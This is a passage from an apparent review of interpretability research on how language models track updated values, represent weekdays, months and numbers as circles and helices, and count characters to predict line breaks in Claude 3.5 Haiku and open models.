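The wrong answers help distinguish a failed search from a wrong choice. With few updates, when models erred, they mostly gave a value from just before the newest one. They had found the right key but narrowly missed the right update, much as a blurred index would lead to a neighbouring group. With more updates, the wrong answers came from much further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the text, or no value for the key, though many wrong answers still came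 from the first few updates.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared this effect with the reverse one, in which newer information disrupts the recall of older information. In all 39 models tested, old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than new values disrupted the recall of old ones. People learning pairs of items typically show the opposite pattern. When models failed to recall a new value, they tended to give an early one instead, whereas failures to recall an old value looked more like unsuccessful searches. Made-up values accounted for less than 1% of results in both cases, so the frequent made-up values that Wang and Sun saw at high loads may depend on the test or the models.

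*Lost in the Middle* describes a position bias that favours both the first and the last items. In the latest-value test, however, these two preferences conflict, and models don't always return the last value. More than 97% of the wrong answers in the 39-model study gave the user no sign of uncertainty. Models explicitly declined to answer in 8.6% of the cases where they failed to recall a new value, and never when they failed to recall an old one.

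## Circular and periodic features for months, weekdays and numbers

Token position and item index keep growing as a text gets longer, but some quantities start again after a fixed number of steps. Monday follows Sunday, January follows December, and the last digit of a number goes back to 0 after 9. A periodic feature is a direction or plane in activation space whose value repeats at a fixed interval, called its period. For day number $n$, a plane with period 7 could hold the point

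$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

which spaces the seven days evenly around a circle. If a model stored the day as a single number from 1 to 7, Sunday and Monday would be as far apart as possible. On the circle they are neighbours, and "two days later" is the same turn of about 103 degrees from any day.

Unlike months and weekdays, integers don't repeat, so a circle of period 10 can't distinguish 4 from 14. A helix can, because it adds a coordinate that grows steadily with the number. The circles are still useful because those with short periods separate neighbouring numbers. On a circle of period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while on a circle of period 2 they are on opposite sides. GPT-2's position table is also a helix, but it encodes the positions of tokens rather than their meaning.

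### Addition by rotation in small networks

A model can also use circles to calculate. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to answer the others correctly.

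The network turns each input $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for a few speeds $w = 2\pi k/113$. Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs into $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, using the same angle-sum identities that shift a position in the sinusoidal formula. Because this adds angles, a sum of 113 or more wraps around without an extra step. The output layer scores each candidate answer $c$ by summing $\cos w(a+b-c)$ over the speeds. The score is highest when $c$ is the right remainder, because every cosine is then 1.

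One speed would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 is one short of 113. The network used five speeds, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores only 1.40.

Sums of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five speeds reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence, but only for one kind of network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms for the same task.

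Models can also use rotation to multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication converts it to addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. Earlier researchers found no simple pattern because they looked for waves along the numbers rather than along the exponents.

### Calendar circles in language models

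These small networks did only modular arithmetic. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and plotted what each group represented. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, weekdays and months formed circles in calendar order.

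Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, even though it has circular features for weekdays and months.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use their circles, Engels and colleagues took the vector at the word "Monday" and moved its point on the circle to another day's position. They set the part of the vector outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's. When they tried points all over the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

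These models therefore use the circle to identify which day the question starts from. But the edit changed the input before any calculation took place, so it can't show whether the models then rotate around the circle to find the answer.

### A helix for ordinary numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the vector for a number $a$ with a line and four circles:

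$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. For 14, the period-2 circle encodes that the number is even, the period-10 circle encodes its last digit, 4, and the line and the period-100 circle distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by replacing the vector for one number in an addition problem with the helix fit for another. In 30 + 5, for example, they replaced the vector for 30 with the fit for 14 and measured how much the score for the new correct answer, 19, rose. At the best layer, copying the full vector from a run on 14 + 5 raised the score by 8.34 on average, compared with 7.21 for the helix fit, 6.13 for a fit using nine principal components and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers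 in scrambled order had no such effect. Deleting the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

The helix did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors probably contain other structure that the model uses for those tasks.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add by rotation, largely because a helix for $a+b$ fits the last token's vector well. That fit is good evidence that the models store the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they compute it by rotation, since another method could also produce a helix.

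### Six months after August

A language model thus has two ways to work out "six months after August". It could rotate around the calendar circle, as the small networks do, or it could add ordinary numbers and convert the result. With January as month 1, the two methods go as follows:

| Step | Rotation in 12 steps | Addition, then conversion |
|---|---|---|
| August | 240° | 8 |
| Six months | 180° | 6 |
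| Combined | 420°, the same as 60° | 14 |
| Answer | February, at 60° | 14 − 12 = 2, February |

Both give the right answer, so only the intermediate result can distinguish them. A circle with 12 steps has no separate place for 14.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the 14 in Llama 3.1 8B. They first located the calculation by swapping small parts of the last token's vector between prompts. Just before the feed-forward step of layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed as predicted more than 90% of the time. Just after that step, they could change the answer itself but could no longer reliably change the starting month. Prompts about weekdays, hours and plain addition gave similar results at the same layer.

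They then copied the part that holds the result from one kind of prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. In this second test, the model gave the predicted sum for more than 60% of the month prompts, counting an odd error in which it answered 114 instead of 14, and it never answered with a month.

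The clearest evidence comes from sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, which both mean September. Rotation on a 12-step circle would give them the same point, but copying the two results into an addition problem produced different numbers. For questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied result still gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of tests. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

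The errors support the same conclusion. On a circle, "four months after November" is no harder than "four months after January". But Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% of the rest. Part of this gap arises because larger sums are harder in general, but accuracy was already down to 68% for sums from 13 to 24, which wrap past December only once.

### Periods of 2, 5 and 10

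Feucht and colleagues also found circles at layer 18, but with decimal periods instead of 7, 12 or 24. They trained probes on addition problems to read the sum's position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and a few larger numbers, then used the same probes to edit answers about dates and times. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so changing the position on each circle to the one for 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July".

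On average, these edits worked for months, weekdays and hours. For weekdays, periods of 2, 5 and 10 were enough, while the edits for months and hours also used 20 and 50. But the edits had to be ten times stronger than the natural signal, and results varied between prompts. The edits worked well on "seven months after January" but mostly failed on "three months after January".

Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's feed-forward step, do most of the adding. Each responds periodically to the sum, and neurons with the same period together produce a vector that points to the sum's place on that circle. Setting all 28 to zero lowered accuracy as follows:

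| Task | Normal | 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% |

With only these 28 neurons active in that step, addition accuracy was 86%. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer, as expected if the period-2 circle separates a number such as 14 from 13 and 15.

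The evidence is weakest for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into addition problems, the numbers came out four too high, as if Monday were day 5. Edits with probes worked best with Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. The researchers have no good explanation, and suggest that weekdays lack a standard numbering. They also didn't trace how the model turns 14 into "February", and they studied only one model.

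### How a circle can exist without doing the calculation

Llama still represents the months in a circle. This circle appears in most layers at the word "August", but a circle for the answer appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition in layer 18. The search covered only the five directions with the most variation, so it could have missed a faint circle. But a faint circle would not explain why 9 and 21 lead to different numbers.

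The two findings are compatible if the points on the circle serve only as labels for the months. To add 8 for August, later layers only have to map August's vector to 8, which they could do with twelve distinct points in any arrangement. Moving the point from August to May would change the answer because the model would then add 5 instead. Engels and colleagues' edits would therefore succeed whether or not the model calculates by rotation. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so it is also possible that Mistral calculates differently from Llama 3.1.

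More recent work on weekdays supports this view. Engels and colleagues had found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

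They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the vector for "Wednesday" halfway to the next or previous day on the circle. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the vector equally far along a direction outside the circle, which they had obtained by comparing late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

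The space between days doesn't seem to represent uncertainty about the day either. When a prompt left it unclear whether the day was Monday or Tuesday, the vectors mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

Gupta and colleagues moved a vector around the weekday circle at layer 2. The later response changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the seven days behave like separate states. Part of this pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, which are separate tokens, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those scores.

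### Why months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from how often words appear near each other, which could explain why it forms even if models don't need it to calculate. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on the interval between them, so January and February are about as closely linked as November and December.

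A smaller case with the four seasons shows how this leads to a circle. Suppose the association is 3 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbouring seasons and 1 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table of associations is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&1&2\\ 2&3&2&1\\ 1&2&3&2\\ 2&1&2&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front, which makes the matrix *circulant*. Multiplying it by $(1,0,-1,0)$ gives $(2,0,-2,0)$, the same vector doubled. A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scaling factor (here 2) is its eigenvalue. The vector $(0,1,0,-1)$ is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The two vectors are the values of a cosine and a sine at four evenly spaced points.

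Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one fixed vector per word, approximately use these eigenvectors as coordinates, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Winter lies at $(1,0)$, spring at $(0,1)$, summer at $(-1,0)$ and autumn at $(0,-1)$, so the seasons form a circle in the right order. A third eigenvector has the same value for every season, so it can't distinguish them, and the fourth has an eigenvalue of zero.

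The same thing happens with twelve months. If $c(d)$ is the association at an interval of $d$ months, then for any whole number $k$

$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}$$

and the sine with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. When association falls steadily with the interval, the slowest wave, $k = 1$, has the largest eigenvalue apart from the constant one. It accounts for most of the variation between months and gives the circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open, rippled curve for them, and Karkada and colleagues found such curves in word embeddings and language models.

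In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured how closely real text fits the assumption. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the interval between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in their association. The predicted and actual positions of the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. They also extended the theory to other symmetries and predicted how embeddings arrange the chords in Bach's chorales.

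The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted every association between two months from their Wikipedia table, and the 11 months they used (they left out May, which is ambiguous) still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite, which gives enough information to order the months. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but number words, which have no season, were not.

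The proofs apply to word embeddings, but the shapes they predict also match those in large language models. Word embeddings are the simplest case of a circle that involves no calculation, because they are only a table of vectors.

### Why numbers have decimal periods

Number features are very similar across models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them. Probes built from sine waves read numbers from ordinary sentences with more than 90% accuracy in most tests.

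In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish two easily confused properties. A spike is an unusually strong wave of some period across the number vectors. Separability means that a linear probe can sort numbers by their remainder after division by that period. Suppose some coordinate is on average 1 higher for even numbers than for odd ones, which produces a spike at period 2. If each number's value on that coordinate is within 0.1 of its group's average, a single threshold separates even from odd. If the values vary by up to 50 from the average, the spike is still there, but the coordinate is almost useless for telling even from odd.

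Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every examined model that had learned from ordinary text, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, had a larger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But probes on the LSTM's number vectors did no better than chance.

To find out what produces separability, Fu and colleagues trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer on altered versions of its text. They measured how well a probe could read the last digit, with 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect score:

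| Training text | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45 |
| Only two tokens of context | 41 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 29 |
| Every number replaced at random, same overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes remained after all these changes. The words around a number and the other numbers nearby both help make its remainder readable. The score also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights in training. With the unaltered text, it was 85 with Muon and 72 with the more common AdamW.

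Training on arithmetic alone can produce the same features. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, using a tokenizer that splits them into groups of three. To add 123,700 and 456,500, the model must output 200 as the last group and carry 1, which requires calculating 700 + 500 modulo 1,000. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 are useful here because all three numbers divide 1,000. With both optimizers, numbers became nearly perfectly separable by these remainders.

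When every number and every sum fitted into one token, nothing had to wrap around. The features then varied with the optimizer and the random starting point, and probes stayed near chance. The features also depended on the number base. Training on base-15 addition gave periods of 3, 5 and 15, while base 16, which can't be split into coprime factors, gave no separable remainders.

### Where the two explanations part

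Both explanations trace periodic features to regularities in the training data, and both allow for a visible pattern that the model doesn't use. Replacing numbers at random destroyed all information about which words and numbers appear together. The spikes remained, so the overall frequencies of numbers are enough to produce them. But separability disappeared, as Karkada and colleagues' theory would suggest if useful geometry comes from co-occurrence.

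That theory does not cover the addition experiments, because the models never saw ordinary language and the periods they learned changed with the number base. The LSTM and the transformer learned from the same text, so their different results are also evidence that the data doesn't explain everything. Word2vec, the kind of model for which the theory works best, scored only 29 on the last-digit test.

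Symmetry alone doesn't explain the decimal periods either. If the association between numbers simply declined with the distance between them, waves with long periods would dominate and period 10 would not stand out. Some other factor must favor base 10, perhaps people's preference for round numbers in text or, when models are trained on addition, the tokenizer.

Fu and colleagues leave open whether calendar words can also have spikes without separability. In Llama 3.1, weekdays seem to be separable. Gupta and colleagues added each of the seven days to the end of the same web passages and subtracted the effect common to all the days. The resulting vectors formed seven distinct clusters. They compared only trained models, so the result doesn't show whether architecture and optimizer matter for weekdays as they do for numbers.

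## Counting characters to decide where a line ends

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict text like this, a language model has to output a newline, the token that ends a line, whenever the next word wouldn't fit. A person can see the margin, but a model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem, from the input tokens to the predicted newline. Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curve, much as other models represent numbers and months, but it first has to calculate that number from the lengths of the tokens.

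### The task and the data

One test prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with the unfinished 42-character line "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters, counting the space, and bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46.

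The prompt doesn't state the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. Each line gives a lower bound on the width, because its last word fit, and an upper bound, because the following word didn't. The model then has to count the characters since the last newline, work out how many remain, and compare that number with the length of the next word.

To build a larger dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5, breaking only between words. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line. Using many widths also separates the number of characters already on a line from the number remaining, which would otherwise change together. After 40 characters, a line has 10 left if the width is 50 and 60 left if it is 100.

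### Adding up token lengths

The token embeddings already contain information about token length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a rough circle, with an oscillation in a third direction.

The model has to add these lengths up to get a count, but attention computes weighted averages. A head that spread its attention evenly over the line would output the average token length, regardless of how many tokens the line had. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple head that avoids this by using the last newline as an attention sink. Each token since the newline gets a fixed weight, say 0.05, and the newline gets the rest but adds nothing to the output. After tokens of 5, 3 and 6 characters, the output is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, and another token of 4 characters raises it to 0.9. At 20 tokens, the token weights add up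 to 1 and leave none for the newline, so longer lines need several heads whose counts start at different places.

The real heads in Haiku's first layer (layer 0) do something similar but less exact. The head L0H1 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Its output raises the model's estimate for some counts and lowers it for others:

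| L0H1 attends to | Counts it raises | Counts it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Short tokens, under 4 characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Long tokens, 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10–35 |

If the head no longer attends to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, or 40 characters at five characters per token. The head then adjusts this estimate according to whether the recent tokens are short or long. Other heads do the same with different starting points.

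Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, so their estimate accounts for 93% of the variation in the true count. Heads in layer 1 refine this estimate by combining it with token lengths, and eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. The feed-forward layers contribute about a quarter as much to the count as attention does.

The result is still approximate. After layer 1, a probe that chooses among the 150 possible counts is typically off by 5 characters. The representation becomes more precise over the next two layers.

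### Ten features on one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the count with a sparse dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features responded to the number of characters in the line, each over its own range. At the word "called" in the example, the features covering about 35 to 55 characters and about 45 to 65 characters were both active. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features distinguish small counts more finely than large ones.

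These features resemble place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls such an arrangement tiling, in which features with overlapping ranges jointly encode a position along a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 residual vectors for each count from 1 to 150 to see the curve. The averages follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. This curve is a feature manifold, along which the count varies smoothly. The ten features mark points on it, and mixing two or three neighbouring features approximates the counts in between well.

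A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which alone would have suggested that the model stores the count as a single number. The researchers began with such probes and activation patching but made little progress. They later realised they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

### Why not one dimension, or 150?

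If the counts lay along a single dimension, neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish, because rescaling would squeeze a long straight line of 150 counts together. The same would have happened to GPT-2's position table if its positions had lain on a straight line.

A single dimension also makes it difficult to compare the count with the line width. If each is stored as one number, an attention score can only multiply them. A count of 45 at width 50 gives 2,250, and a count of 60 at width 80 gives 4,800, so the line with 20 characters left scores higher than the one with 5 left. A head could subtract the two numbers if it also had a constant entry, as in the construction for NoPE models, but neighbouring counts would still be too close together.

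Giving each count its own direction at right angles to all the others would take 150 dimensions, which is much of the space that the residual stream needs for other information. The direction for 42 would also be no closer to the direction for 43 than to the one for 120, so a small error in the estimate would be as harmful as a large one.

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and it produces ripples. Suppose the 150 counts lie on a circle, to avoid the complication of end points, and each vector should resemble only its close neighbours. As with the months, this pattern of similarities is a sum of waves. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps a constant and the two slowest waves, each with a cosine and a sine. If the desired peak is very narrow, the waves have about equal strength, and the similarity between two counts that are $d$ apart is roughly

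$$c(d) \approx \frac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi d}{150}\right)$$

| Difference between counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The similarity between the vectors for two counts should fall to zero as the counts get further apart and stay there, but without the faster waves it falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. It also occurs in Haiku, where the vectors for moderately distant counts point in partly opposite directions, while those for more distant counts are slightly similar again.

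The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. This suggests that ringing arises whenever many ordered points have to share a few dimensions. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components do. The curve isn't made of perfect waves, partly because the features widen.

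### Comparing the count with the width

The model stores a line's width at the newline that ends it, apparently by counting the characters between neighbouring newlines much as it counts those in the current line. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then compare this width with the current count. The current token's query contains the count, and the newline's key contains the width.

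In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and an equal line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the count and width curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. If the offset were 5, for example, the head would attend most strongly to the newline at 45 characters when the width is 50, and at 95 when the width is 100. The same head therefore works for lines of any width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

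This works because the curve is close to a set of waves, so a rotation can move every count forward by the same amount, as in the sinusoidal formula and RoPE. A curve that merely packs many points into a small space doesn't generally have such a rotation. Designers supplied the positions for those two encodings, but Haiku learned both quantities that its boundary heads compare.

A single boundary head can't tell the model exactly how many characters are left on a line, because its output rises and then falls as the end approaches and is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses groups of about three heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, but their sum follows a curve that separates the different numbers of remaining characters. Two dimensions hold 92% of the variance of this representation. The researchers found one such head, predicted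 that there had to be others, and then found them.

They didn't establish how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width. It might use the longest line, or an average weighted toward recent lines.

### Deciding whether the word fits

About 90% of the way through the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A single weighted sum can then subtract the remaining characters from the token length. In the example, "aluminum" needs 9 characters and 8 remain, so the difference is 1 and the model should break the line. For "tin", the difference is 4 − 8 = −4, and the word fits. A flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

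Gurnee and colleagues located this boundary using averages and then tested it on real text. It predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place with a line break scored higher than a randomly chosen place without one 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku has to predict the next word to estimate its length.

The account of this stage is less complete than that of the earlier ones. The researchers didn't find how the model handles long words that consist of several tokens. An ideal predictor would also give the newline the probability of every word too long to fit. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since removing the newlines from a prompt changed its predictions in other ways.

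### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the dimensions that represent the character count from one early layer. Predictions got much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random dimensions.

In a more precise intervention, the researchers changed the count at "called" in the aluminium example. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for 42 characters and added the average for another count. They adjusted the preceding word to match. Making this change within the six dimensions alone altered whether the model broke the line. They did the same with the number of remaining characters, and the probability of a newline again changed with the substituted value. Haiku therefore uses both quantities, at least in this prompt.

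### The "@@" illusion

The heads that count characters have other uses. In a git diff, which lists changes to code, "@@" marks the start of a section. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead, perhaps because a line count may need to start there.

This suggested that "@@" could disrupt the character count in ordinary prose. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length. As predicted, the heads split their attention between the newline and "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

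They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Without an insertion, the newline had a probability of 0.79, and with most pairs it remained the top prediction. A few pairs had a large effect, mainly ones that occur in code or as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous newline also tended to reduce the probability of the next one more. This is only a correlation, but the researchers had predicted the effect of "@@" from how the heads work.

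The illusion also affected the model's answers to direct questions about length. When the model had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, one of which had "@@" inserted, its choice depended on how much text came after the symbol, as if the count had restarted there.

### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's activations, so they looked for the curve in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, then fitted a linear probe for the count at every layer. Where they published only a range of accuracies for a model's family, the table gives that range:

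| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

Most of these models represent the count along a smooth curve, and in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B, sparse autoencoder features tile that curve much as they do in Haiku. But the signal is strongest in later layers than it is in Haiku, and three dimensions are usually enough to represent it. Size doesn't explain which models predict line breaks well. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted only 19.7% of the breaks, far fewer than Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data explains the difference,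 but they didn't test this.

Even if a probe can read the character count from a model, the model may also not predict line breaks well. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicted far more breaks. The probe did poorly on Gemma-3-4B, yet every model in that family predicted at least 63.9% of the breaks.

Because every line had the same width, the character count and the number of remaining characters always added up to 150, so the probe could have been detecting either one. The curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, almost exactly the range the researchers sampled, so its shape may partly reflect their choice of data. The researchers also didn't intervene on the models.

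Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found that layer 5 represents the character count as a helix, with three dimensions holding 96.8% of the variance between the average activations for different counts. Deleting those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. This model therefore also uses the count when it breaks lines.

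They then tested whether a cleaner helix would improve performance. They trained small additions to the weights in two ways and measured how far the model's line breaks were from the correct width:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 |
| Trained to predict the newlines | 4.6 |
| Trained only to bring its vectors closer to an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Original, with the helix copied from either trained version | 12.9 |

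Training on the helix nearly halved the error, even though the model got no feedback on its line breaks. But copying the cleaner helix into the original model reduced the error by almost nothing, so most of the improvement must come from other changes the training made. Training on newlines also reduced the error more than training on the helix did, though it hardly sharpened the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the original model's helix coordinates, 73% after newline training and 93% after helix training.

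The original model's main weakness may therefore not be a noisy count. Newline training helped most when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines, reducing the error from 32.9 to 6.8 characters. The line width is hard to infer from so few lines, and the training may have made the model better at inferring it.

### Counting down to other limits

A limit can also be a number of words instead of a line width. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, nearly all the sentences had exactly the requested number of words.

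The model stored the target length at the token "-word" in the request. Copying that token's vector from a request for a shorter sentence made the model ready to end the sentence early, but only if the vector was copied at layer 18 or earlier. Three heads in that layer read the target from this token. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, so their combined output grows as the end approaches.

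The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. The researchers gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and then a third. They replaced the vectors at the marks that ended the first two strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

These heads also resemble Haiku's boundary heads in their geometry. Their keys encode the target length and their queries encode the current position, on two aligned curves with the same ringing. For two of the three heads, a query matches a key best when the position equals the target length. This extends the finding to another company's model and another task, but it isn't a fully independent replication, because two of the three researchers had worked on the Haiku study.

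The researchers also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output resembled their output near the end of a sentence. They found similar output near the end of tweets, DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes and the cells of text tables, all of which have a predictable length. They picked these examples by hand and didn't intervene on them, so the heads might be active there without affecting the prediction.

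### Brackets, indentation and tables

Other ordered quantities fit the account less well. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied four of them in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the order of magnitude of a number.

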